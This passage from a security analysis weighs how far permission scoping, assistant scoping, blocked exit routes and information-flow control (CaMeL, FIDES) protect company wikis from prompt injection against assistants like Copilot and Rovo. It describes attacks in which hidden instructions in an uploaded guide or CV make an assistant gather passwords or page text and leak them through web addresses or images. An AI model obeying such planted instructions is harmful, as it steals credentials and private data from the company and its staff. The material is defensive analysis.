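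The 2022 percentages are more useful than any of the later results because they measure how much was open. They are also less alarming. In the earlier example of a wiki with 2,000 sensitive pages and 20 teams, a 9% open share would let an average employee reach 271 of them, so scoping would keep about 86% from someone who controlled that employee's assistant. A company might still find the loss of 271 sensitive pages intolerable, particularly if one contains a working key. But if wikis resembled these file stores, scoping would limit the exposure considerably.

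The three percentages from 2022 are also close. Sensitive files were about as likely to be open as folders in general, which suggests that companies did little extra to protect sensitive material. Some of it may not have needed protection, because Varonis counts files with personal data as sensitive, and that could include a staff contact list that everyone is supposed to use.

### Why loose permissions last

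Academic studies of shared documents are more independent than these scans, but they are older and smaller. Smetters and Good, who studied one company's document-sharing records, also found that users rarely needed to change who had access, and that the rules they did set were quite complex. Such infrequent changes would explain why a starting setting can last for years, but they don't show that the settings were wrong, because people also leave a setting alone when it suits them.

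Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators who controlled access to files or to physical spaces such as buildings (*Real life challenges in access-control management*, 2009). Several people usually made and applied a policy together, and the people who decided who should have access were not the ones who changed the settings. A manager may therefore know that a project has ended while the administrator who could remove the project's group doesn't. Some organisations also wanted policies that their controls couldn't fully enforce, so administrators resorted to awkward workarounds.

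Ordinary employees find workarounds too. *How users bypass access control* examined the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company and what they said they did when access rules got in their way. It warns that the people who make security decisions often don't see such problems. A company with strict settings could still have loose access in practice, for instance if an employee who can't open a page gets a colleague to paste it into an open one. A permissions scan would record the original page as restricted but wouldn't detect the copied content unless it also examined the text.

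None of these three studies measured what share of a company's documents was open to all staff.

CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports a survey of 279 decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, most of them in the United States. In an access review, someone goes through the list of people with access and removes those who no longer need it. Of the organisations surveyed, 63% put off or limited these reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. Varonis estimated in 2022 that replacing company-wide access to one folder with access for the right people takes six hours, which helps explain the delays. At that rate, one person would need nearly 300 years to fix the 97,638 open folders in its average company, though in practice administrators would change whole groups of folders at once.

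CoreView, which sells software for cleaning up SharePoint access, found that two-thirds of its survey respondents had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint data. The result shows that they were worried, but their permissions may or may not have justified the worry.

Netwrix, another security vendor, surveyed 2,317 professionals at 1,889 organisations in early 2026. According to Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness* (2026), 74% of organisations lacked a unified view of their sensitive data and who could access it. Their own staff probably couldn't say whether premise 2 holds, though lacking that view is different from having loose permissions. Netwrix found that 43% of organisations where AI had greatly increased the number of accounts needing access had suffered a breach in the past year,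 compared with 11% where AI hadn't changed access much. Its chief executive blames the speed at which AI adds accounts and reads data. But companies that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, and some may be better at noticing breaches.

The only evidence of this kind that directly concerns Confluence and Jira comes from people who prepare companies for Rovo. In *What does your Rovo pre-activation permission audit actually cover?*, Prashanth (2026) asked other administrators on Atlassian's forum what they check before turning Rovo on. Gina Paciulli, who works for the Atlassian partner XALT, replied that many teams had never fully audited who could see what. She had come across Confluence spaces meant for particular teams but open to every licensed user, and groups left over from old migrations that nobody owned but that still gave access. People could also still find material in archived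 projects and spaces.

These patterns are specific and plausible, and they match what Atlassian's defaults would produce. But Paciulli gives no numbers, and companies that hire a consultant to review their permissions may have worse permissions than most. Prashanth had also asked how to simulate what a particular user could retrieve through Rovo. Paciulli had no method to offer and wanted to hear of one.

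### What outsiders could read in ServiceNow and Jira

The best-documented measurement of a wiki-like product concerns access from outside the company. ServiceNow sells internal support software that includes knowledge bases, which are collections of articles for staff and sometimes for customers. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for online business applications, spent about a year testing whether he could read these articles without signing in. In research published in 2024, he reported that more than 1,000 installations, nearly 45% of the company installations he tested, exposed articles their owners hadn't meant to publish. These figures imply that he tested at least 2,200 company installations. The exposed articles included personal data, internal system details and working credentials.

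Costello's result has better support than most of the vendors' figures. ServiceNow's chief information security officer publicly thanked him, and the affected organisations confirmed that the material was sensitive. But the 45% is a share of installations, not companies, and some companies had made the same mistake in several installations, possibly because they had copied one from another. Costello also doesn't describe how he chose the installations to test.

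He traces many of the exposures to an old default that let anyone on the internet read a knowledge base with no access rules. ServiceNow reversed this for new installations from the Orlando release onwards, but older ones kept the original setting, and about 60% of those he analysed still had it. Many administrators also used a rule called "Any User" without realising that it includes people who haven't signed in.

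In mid-2022, ServiceNow introduced a rule that blocks anonymous visitors from each new knowledge base unless the customer turns it off. In January 2024, it began contacting customers whose articles might be public, and it has since published instructions for restricting access. Neither company has said how many customers followed them.

Blocking anonymous visitors does little to protect against prompt injection. Any employee who signs in can still read the article, so an assistant limited to that employee's permissions can reach as much as before. An attacker who could previously read the article in a browser now has a reason to go through an employee's assistant.

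Varonis's *No Time to REST* reports a similar scan of Jira. Researchers checked 812 web addresses and found 689 Jira sites with something public, about 84% by Varonis's count. Together, the sites exposed 75,629 tickets. This presentation makes it sound as though most companies publish their tickets by accident.

The averages in the same article suggest otherwise. Varonis gives a total of 75,629 public tickets and an average of 4,448 per site. Both can be right only if the average leaves out sites with no public tickets. Dividing the total by the average would then mean that about 17 sites had any, or 2% of the addresses checked. The same calculation gives about 20 sites with public projects and 629 with public dashboards, which are summary screens. On many large companies' sites, Varonis found only a standard dashboard that revealed nothing except its owner. It also acknowledges that some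 of the content was public on purpose, such as tickets for open-source software.

Atlassian had already changed the confusing settings in 2016, when it renamed the sharing option "Everyone" to "Public", added a warning, and gave administrators a switch to disable public sharing for the whole site. The switch doesn't change dashboards that are already public, so administrators still have to correct each one.

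Varonis explains that Jira administrators sometimes give access to the group "public" because they think it means everyone in the company. Administrators make much the same mistake with "Any User" in ServiceNow. In both cases they probably meant to let all staff read the content, so the error is partly evidence that companies deliberately keep such material open internally.

Employees can read anything a stranger can read without an account, so external scans give a minimum for internal openness. That minimum is substantial for ServiceNow and about 2% of sites for Jira tickets, though the true internal figure for Jira could be anywhere from there to 100%.

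### Passwords in pages and tickets

How much a loose permission matters depends on what the page contains. GitGuardian found 28% of leaked secrets only outside code, and its summary reports another 4% that appeared both in code and in collaboration tools. A company that scans only its code would therefore miss seven of every eight leaks in its collaboration tools.

These figures are shares of leaks, so they don't measure how many wikis contain a password or how many people can read one. A key on a page that two engineers can open counts the same as a key on the company's front page. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) says that credentials in these tools "can be exposed to broader audiences", but it doesn't report who had access to the pages.

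GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers seem to be much less careful when they think only colleagues are reading, and a company wiki is also written for colleagues.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists test credentials and network diagrams among the things intruders look for in Confluence. It notes that a group called LAPSUS$ searched a victim's Confluence and Jira for credentials to more powerful accounts. Prince and colleagues report that after the 2023 break-in at Cloudflare, staff searched tickets for secrets and deleted every HAR file on the wiki. A HAR file records a browser's traffic and can contain the token that keeps the user signed in. People attach these files when reporting faults, so an employee could easily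 leave a credential on a page without typing a password.

### Breaches through one account

Break-ins show how much data a single stolen account can expose. In the clearest case, described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* (2025), Ryan Kramer offered a program that supposedly generated AI art and used it to get into a Disney employee's personal computer. He found the employee's work passwords there and signed in to Disney's Slack. In May 2024 he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of channels.

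If one employee's account can open thousands of channels, a scoped assistant working for that employee could search them too. Premise 1 would hold, but premise 2 would fail badly. The case is limited as evidence because prosecutors don't give the employee's job or the total number of channels, so Kramer may have reached 5% of Disney's Slack or most of it. He also downloaded the data in bulk, which an attacker could not easily do through an assistant that reads a few passages at a time.

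A 2025 breach at the Japanese publisher Nikkei may not show how much one employee could reach. The Record's *Japanese media giant Nikkei reports Slack breach exposing employee and partner records* reports that attackers infected one employee's computer, stole login details and entered the company's Slack, potentially exposing the names, email addresses and chat histories of more than 17,300 people. But SecurityWeek reports that the intruders used employee "accounts", in the plural. If they moved from one account to several, the 17,300 figure doesn't measure any one employee's access.

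The Cloudflare intrusion is weak evidence of how loosely organisations set permissions, because the intruder's access reveals little about what a normal Cloudflare employee could open. The intruder got into Confluence and Jira with a service account that belonged to another application and had administrative rights in Jira, then created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and added it to several groups. The intruder's searches do reveal a lot about what attackers want.

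Breaches also make the news because they are large. The theft of an account that opens only a few harmless pages usually goes unreported. The Disney case shows that one account can give very wide access at a large, well-resourced company, but a handful of such cases can't show how common this is.

### Whether any of this applies to wikis

Wikis are probably more open overall than the file stores Varonis scanned. In SharePoint, an employee chooses to create a company-wide link, while a new Confluence space usually starts out open, and Atlassian encourages teams to keep it that way. Customers seem to follow this advice. K15t's *Five Insights* (2015), a survey of Confluence users, found that the vast majority said they shared content with other teams in their organisation. K15t sells add-ons for Confluence, the survey is over ten years old, and nobody checked the actual permissions, but respondents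 had little reason to exaggerate.

The pattern may differ for sensitive material. Companies often keep payroll and medical records in dedicated systems, and the documents people do restrict may be the ones they worry about most. But the sensitive pages in a wiki are often technical notes, network diagrams and pasted credentials, which the people who wrote them may not consider sensitive. Varonis's categories of personal, health and payment data would capture few of these pages, so its 9% figure is a poor estimate for wikis and could be too high or too low.

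No independent study seems to have measured how much of the content in companies' Confluence, Jira or Notion sites is open to all staff, and the vendors have published no figure either. Confluence's analytics can chart how many items in each space are restricted and how many are open, so Atlassian could presumably publish an average across its customers without naming any of them. However, a count of open items would include harmless pages, such as holiday rules and lunch menus.

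Researchers would also need to know who was supposed to have access to show that permissions are *too* loose. They could run the sampling test described earlier at a random selection of companies, and also ask each page's owner who should be able to read it. Costello's research came closest to showing this, because the affected organisations agreed that the articles shouldn't have been public. Agreement would be harder to get on access inside a company. For example, a team lead may want every engineer to read a page on restoring a database, while the security team wants only four people to read it.

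The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that most organisations leave most of their sensitive wiki pages open to all staff. It does show that most organisations that let Varonis examine their files had some sensitive files open to every employee. In 2022, these made up about a tenth of the sensitive files in Microsoft 365. Many companies probably have some sensitive pages open in Confluence and Jira too, given the default permissions and how rarely people revisit access. For most companies, this leaves premise 2 unproven rather than false. A company that relies on it without checking its own pages is assuming that its employees noticed and restricted every page that needed it, and nothing in this evidence suggests that employees are good at that.

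## Ways to give the assistant less access, and what each costs

If too much of a company's wiki is open, the company can change who may read the pages. It can also leave the permissions alone and let the assistant read less than its user can, stop the assistant's output from leaving, or use software to track where each piece of text may go.

To test all of these remedies against one attack, suppose an engineer in the invented company uploads a poisoned guide like PromptArmor's. Its hidden instructions tell the assistant to find passwords in the wiki, add them to the attacker's web address and open that address. The passwords page is one of the 800 open pages, and the engineer can reach 950 pages in all.

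### Tightening the permissions themselves

Microsoft's guide to preparing for Copilot gives a detailed procedure for SharePoint. Administrators find the risky sites, temporarily restrict Copilot's access to them, correct who can access them, and then lift the restrictions.

Microsoft Purview finds sites where sensitive content is widely shared. SharePoint Advanced Management reports sites that have very large audiences or no owner, and folders that no longer inherit their site's permissions. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) lists this last problem, "broken inheritance", as a common cause of oversharing, along with public sites, a default sharing option that includes everyone, and the built-in group that contains all employees.

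Administrators then ask each risky site's owner to review who has access, down to individual files, and to remove company-wide groups and links. This leaves the decision to someone who probably knows whether a project has ended. Sites without an owner need one before the review can start.

A restricted access control policy can also limit a business-critical site to one group. People can then read a file only if they belong to that group and already have permission to read the file. The policy therefore overrides any careless grant to someone outside the group, much as a restriction on a parent page does in Confluence. Copilot applies the policy, according to Ke and Minasyan, and Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was extending enforcement to Microsoft 365 search.

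Confluence administrators could work in the same order. They would list the spaces that give a role to All Confluence users, start with those for human resources, legal and IT, and remove that class from each space once the people who need the space have their own role in it.

The gains don't last if new content starts out open. Suppose the invented company restricts 600 of its 800 open pages, leaving 20% of the wiki open. If staff then add 1,000 pages and leave 95% of them at an open default, the open share rises to 57.5%. With a default that opens only 10% of new pages, it would fall to 15%. Microsoft therefore follows the clean-up with stricter defaults, such as disabling company-wide sharing groups and requiring a sensitivity label on every new site. Even then, Petri expects permissions to start drifting again as soon as users create new sites, folders and links. EPC Group, a consultancy,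 recommends an assessment every 30 days.

For customers on its E3 licence, Microsoft suggests a pilot of two to four days that starts with the 100 most visited sites. That suits a pilot, which aims to give a few users low-risk content, but the most visited sites aren't necessarily the riskiest. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of an overshared site that holds budgets. Its owner never set proper permissions because most people didn't know the site existed. Petri's order is better for the full clean-up. It starts with the areas a company already knows are sensitive, then fixes ownership and broad access before dealing with unusual cases.

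In the engineer's case, how much this helps depends on who can still open the passwords page. If the company restricts it to the engineering team, the attack still works through her, though it would fail through a salesperson. If only the two people who run the servers can open the page, the attack through her fails too, even though she can still reach 949 of the original 950 pages. But if somebody once pasted the same password into an open ticket, the attacker may still find it there.

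Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of what one user could reach. The available figures are for how long deployment takes. Microsoft says in *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call*, an invitation to its partners, that controlling oversharing sometimes allows deployment to a whole organisation in two to four weeks. That is a claim about how soon a security team approves Copilot, not how much exposure remains. EPC Group estimates four to six weeks for a limited group of users, eight to sixteen weeks for everything, and six months where many individual files are open to all employees. EPC sells this kind of work, but its estimate at least separates easy cases from hard ones.

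Microsoft rates both the effort and the effect on users as medium. It warns that people who relied on the old access may lose it, along with some of the benefits of an open wiki.

### Letting the assistant read less than its user

A company can also leave the engineer's access unchanged and give the assistant access to only some of the pages she can read. She can still open the other pages herself, but an injected instruction can't make the assistant search them.

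Microsoft has offered two ways to do this in SharePoint. Restricted SharePoint Search limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites, with some exceptions. Restricted Content Discovery, described earlier, hides selected sites and leaves everything else searchable. The difference matters most for forgotten sites like the one with the budgets, because the first setting excludes them automatically, while the second hides them only if somebody remembers to add them.

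Microsoft is withdrawing the approved list. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), customers have been unable to turn it on since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working by 31 January 2027. Microsoft won't transfer the settings, and Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (2026) says that moving to Restricted Content Discovery may trigger licensing requirements. An administrator could imitate the approved list by hiding every site with Restricted Content Discovery and releasing them one at a time, but Microsoft cautions that overusing the setting leaves Copilot with less to draw on and leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers.

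The approved list did not strictly limit Copilot, which could still use a person's emails and chats, files that others had shared directly with them, files they had viewed or edited, and files from sites they often visited. Copilot could use only the latest 2,000 of these files, but for a finance manager, those are probably the ones an attacker would want.

Restricted Content Discovery had a similar gap, an exception for recently used files, which Microsoft is removing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) calls the exception a corner case whose removal won't have a dramatic effect. That is probably right for ordinary searches, but the change may matter more for injection attacks, because the exception covered the files the victim had been working on. The setting still can't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and it doesn't affect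 searches that start inside the hidden site.

Companies can also restrict the assistant's access file by file, using a data loss prevention policy and sensitivity labels, some of which Purview can apply automatically. This protects a confidential file on an otherwise ordinary site. It doesn't protect unlabelled files, which could easily include a page of notes with a password in the middle. It also failed to protect some correctly labelled emails during the fault in early 2026.

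Rovo's controls are coarser. Administrators can block Rovo for a particular app, but this controls where people can use the assistant, not which data it can read. According to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access*, if AI is active for any app on a site, Rovo can use data from all the apps there. Blocking Rovo for Confluence therefore removes the AI features from Confluence, but Rovo in Jira can still read the wiki, including the engineer's 950 pages. Blocking one Jira product is also not enough to remove Rovo's chat and AI-powered search, which remain available until administrators have blocked every Jira product on the site.

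On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also choose which groups get Rovo, as Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* describes. This leaves an attacker fewer accounts to target. If the human resources managers and the administrators had no Rovo, no attack through Rovo Chat could reach the 50 restricted human resources pages. But those employees would lose the assistant, and they may have the most to search through. Customers on cheaper plans can't do this, and one has asked for it in Atlassian's *Allow group-based Rovo access control on Standard and Premium plans*.

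Many companies would want to keep particular spaces out of Rovo Chat. Varonis recommends leaving legal, human resources and finance material out of Rovo's scope. However, Atlassian's *Ability to define knowledge scope for Rovo Chat*, an undated request in the company's issue tracker, says that Chat draws on the whole organisation's knowledge and that no workaround exists. A similar request, Atlassian's *Ability to restrict Rovo per App specific containers (Spaces, Projects, Folders)*, adds that a few sensitive projects end up blocking adoption for everybody. Builders of Rovo agents can already limit them to chosen spaces or pages, which is the control the first request seeks for Chat.

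Removing connectors is simpler and can reduce access further. In the earlier example, disconnecting SharePoint would stop one employee's assistant from reading 26,250 files, including any text added by people who can write there. Employees would then have to search SharePoint separately. A company that wants to keep the connector can list up to 50 SharePoint sites or Google shared drives to allow or block, but not single files or folders. Atlassian's *Manage blocklist and allowlist* says that these lists control what Rovo indexes, but that Chat can also fetch outside data when someone makes a request, using that person's own access. Another kind of connector uses links that people have shared and needs no administrator setup, so Rovo may contain some outside content even if the company has connected nothing.

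A much tighter option is to use an agent that can be limited to named pages, such as one of Notion's Custom Agents. Suppose the support team gives an agent access to the refund policy and nine related pages. If the engineer hands that agent the poisoned guide, the hidden instructions can make it search ten pages instead of 950, and the passwords page isn't among them. Notion lists each agent in the share menu of every page it can read, so a page's owner can see the agent and remove it immediately.

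Such an agent can't answer questions about holidays or server faults, and somebody has to keep its list of pages current. As with BudgetBot, one badly chosen page can also give the agent's users more access than they had. Named pages suit repetitive work, such as refund requests, but not questions from an engineer who doesn't know where to look for the answer.

An assistant could instead ask her to pick a space for each request and search only there. If the software enforced her choice, no wording in the guide could widen the search. She would have to think briefly before each request, and the limit works only when she has a rough idea where to look.

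### Closing the exit routes

In the attack on the engineer's assistant, the attacker gets the password only when the assistant opens the attacker's address. Blocking that step stops the theft, and the engineer can still search all 950 pages she is entitled to read.

A company using Rovo can easily block the wrong step. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes separate settings for searching the web and opening public web pages. Both are on by default, and an administrator can turn off search while leaving page access on. PromptArmor's attack worked with search off, and PromptArmor mentions only the search setting. The obvious response is to turn off page access too, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether this stops the attack, and Atlassian warns that tools from connected apps may still work.

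A switch usually turns off one feature, but text can leave through any software that makes a request or saves a result. A limit on the pages that Rovo opens may not cover images, which the browser loads, and it doesn't affect comments on tickets. Blocking images from outside addresses also blocks some legitimate ones. Allowing images only from approved sites is less disruptive but weaker, as EchoLeak showed. Administrators therefore need a list of every action that the assistant and the software around it can take and who can read each result, and they need to update it whenever a connector or tool is added.

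Varonis recommends disabling browsing agents and multi-step automation that nobody relies on. A support team that never asks Rovo to research the web would lose almost nothing, but a team that uses it to compare suppliers would lose its reason for having the tool.

Some assistants have to send information out to do their job. A support assistant must be able to answer customers, so the usual safeguard is to have a person approve each reply. That works only if the software waits for approval before sending anything. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises another PromptArmor demonstration, in which a CV with hidden instructions led Notion AI to add an image to a hiring tracker. The image's address contained the tracker's text. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but it had already saved the edit and the browser had already requested the image, so refusing could not stop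 the text from being sent.

Approval also depends on people noticing something rare. Suppose a support team sends 200 replies a day and one in 10,000 contains stolen text. The reviewer will see one bad reply about every 50 working days. At half a minute per reply, the checks take 100 minutes a day. A reviewer would probably spot a password in a short reply, but could miss it inside a long web address. Approval is more useful when reviewers get few requests and can see the full text and where it will be sent.

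### Tracking where each piece of text may go

Information-flow control, which labels data by who may see it and blocks any step that would send it to others, can decide when to ask. The earlier rule was that text from page *x* may go to place *y* only if everyone who can read *y* can also read *x*. If a reply draws on several pages, its permitted readers are those who can read all of them:

*R*(reply) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

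Since a model may mix in anything it has read, two research systems from 2025 control what it sees.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request but not the documents, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the documents and extracts values such as dates or names, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

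If the engineer asks CaMeL to organise her tickets, the program might read the tickets, extract sorting rules from the guide and update the tickets. It has no step that opens a web address, and the hidden instructions can't add one because the model that reads them doesn't write the program. If her request did require opening a page, the policy could still block an address containing text from the wiki. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so bad advice in the guide could still leave her tickets badly sorted.

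CaMeL was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, chat, banking and travel, some with planted instructions. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. Its models also had to process nearly three times as much text, which makes each request slower and more expensive. CaMeL has particular trouble when the right steps depend on what a document says, as when a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests.

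Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe a different design, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. When a search returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it under a name that the planning model can pass along without reading the text. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a separate model can supply it in a restricted form, such as yes or no, that cannot contain an instruction. Once the planner has read untrusted text directly, the policy blocks actions with serious consequences. These policies stopped the AgentDojo attacks, and hiding the text let FIDES complete more tasks safely than label tracking alone. In the engineer's case, the planner would be acting on an untrusted guide, so FIDES would block it from opening the address.

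Both results come from simulated offices much smaller than a company's wiki. A real wiki would also need labels, which would most naturally come from its existing permissions. The table shows what happens in the invented company when software labels each page with the people who can open it.

| Page the assistant has read | Label | Copy to an open page | Send to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted salary page | Human resources | Blocked | Blocked |
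| Salary plan drafted in an open space | All staff | Allowed | Blocked |
| Passwords page | All staff | Allowed | Blocked |
| Refund policy | All staff | Allowed | Blocked |
| Refund policy, marked as suitable for customers | All staff and customers | Allowed | Allowed |

When nearly every page is open, nearly every label reads "all staff". The labels still stop the engineer's attack, because the attacker's website is outside the company. But they don't keep one team's information from another, so they give less protection against a dishonest colleague. The salary plan, for example, can go anywhere inside the company because its author mistakenly left it open to all staff and its label copies that setting. An open wiki with working labels would still be safer from a stranger's instruction than a well-restricted wiki without them.

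Trust labels have a similar weakness. If the software trusts any page that an employee wrote, it will also trust an instruction that a salesperson adds to an open page. If it trusts only pages with a few approved editors, most of the wiki becomes untrusted, and the assistant can do little after reading an untrusted page.

The main ongoing work, shown in the last two rows, is marking each page that customers may see, and any of those marks can be wrong. CaMeL reduces the number of marks needed because it tracks each value separately. A reply built only from the refund policy carries that page's label, even if the assistant also looked at a restricted page during the same request.

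### What official bodies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, and calls them "inherently confusable". SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, so it recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs.

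OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives more specific advice in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. It recommends running an assistant's tools with the permissions of the person asking, which is permission scoping. It also recommends removing unneeded tools, giving the rest as little access as possible and requiring approval for high-impact actions. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that fetches any web address, which is the kind of tool used in PromptArmor's attack on Rovo.

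In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection will succeed whenever a model reads untrusted text. It also suggests using several models with different permissions, which is roughly how CaMeL keeps the model that reads the guide from using the tools.

None of these bodies measures how much each safeguard reduces losses, so their advice is expert judgement and doesn't settle which safeguard a company should pay for first. The NCSC says that if a company can't accept the risk that remains after applying the safeguards, the task may be a poor use for a language model.
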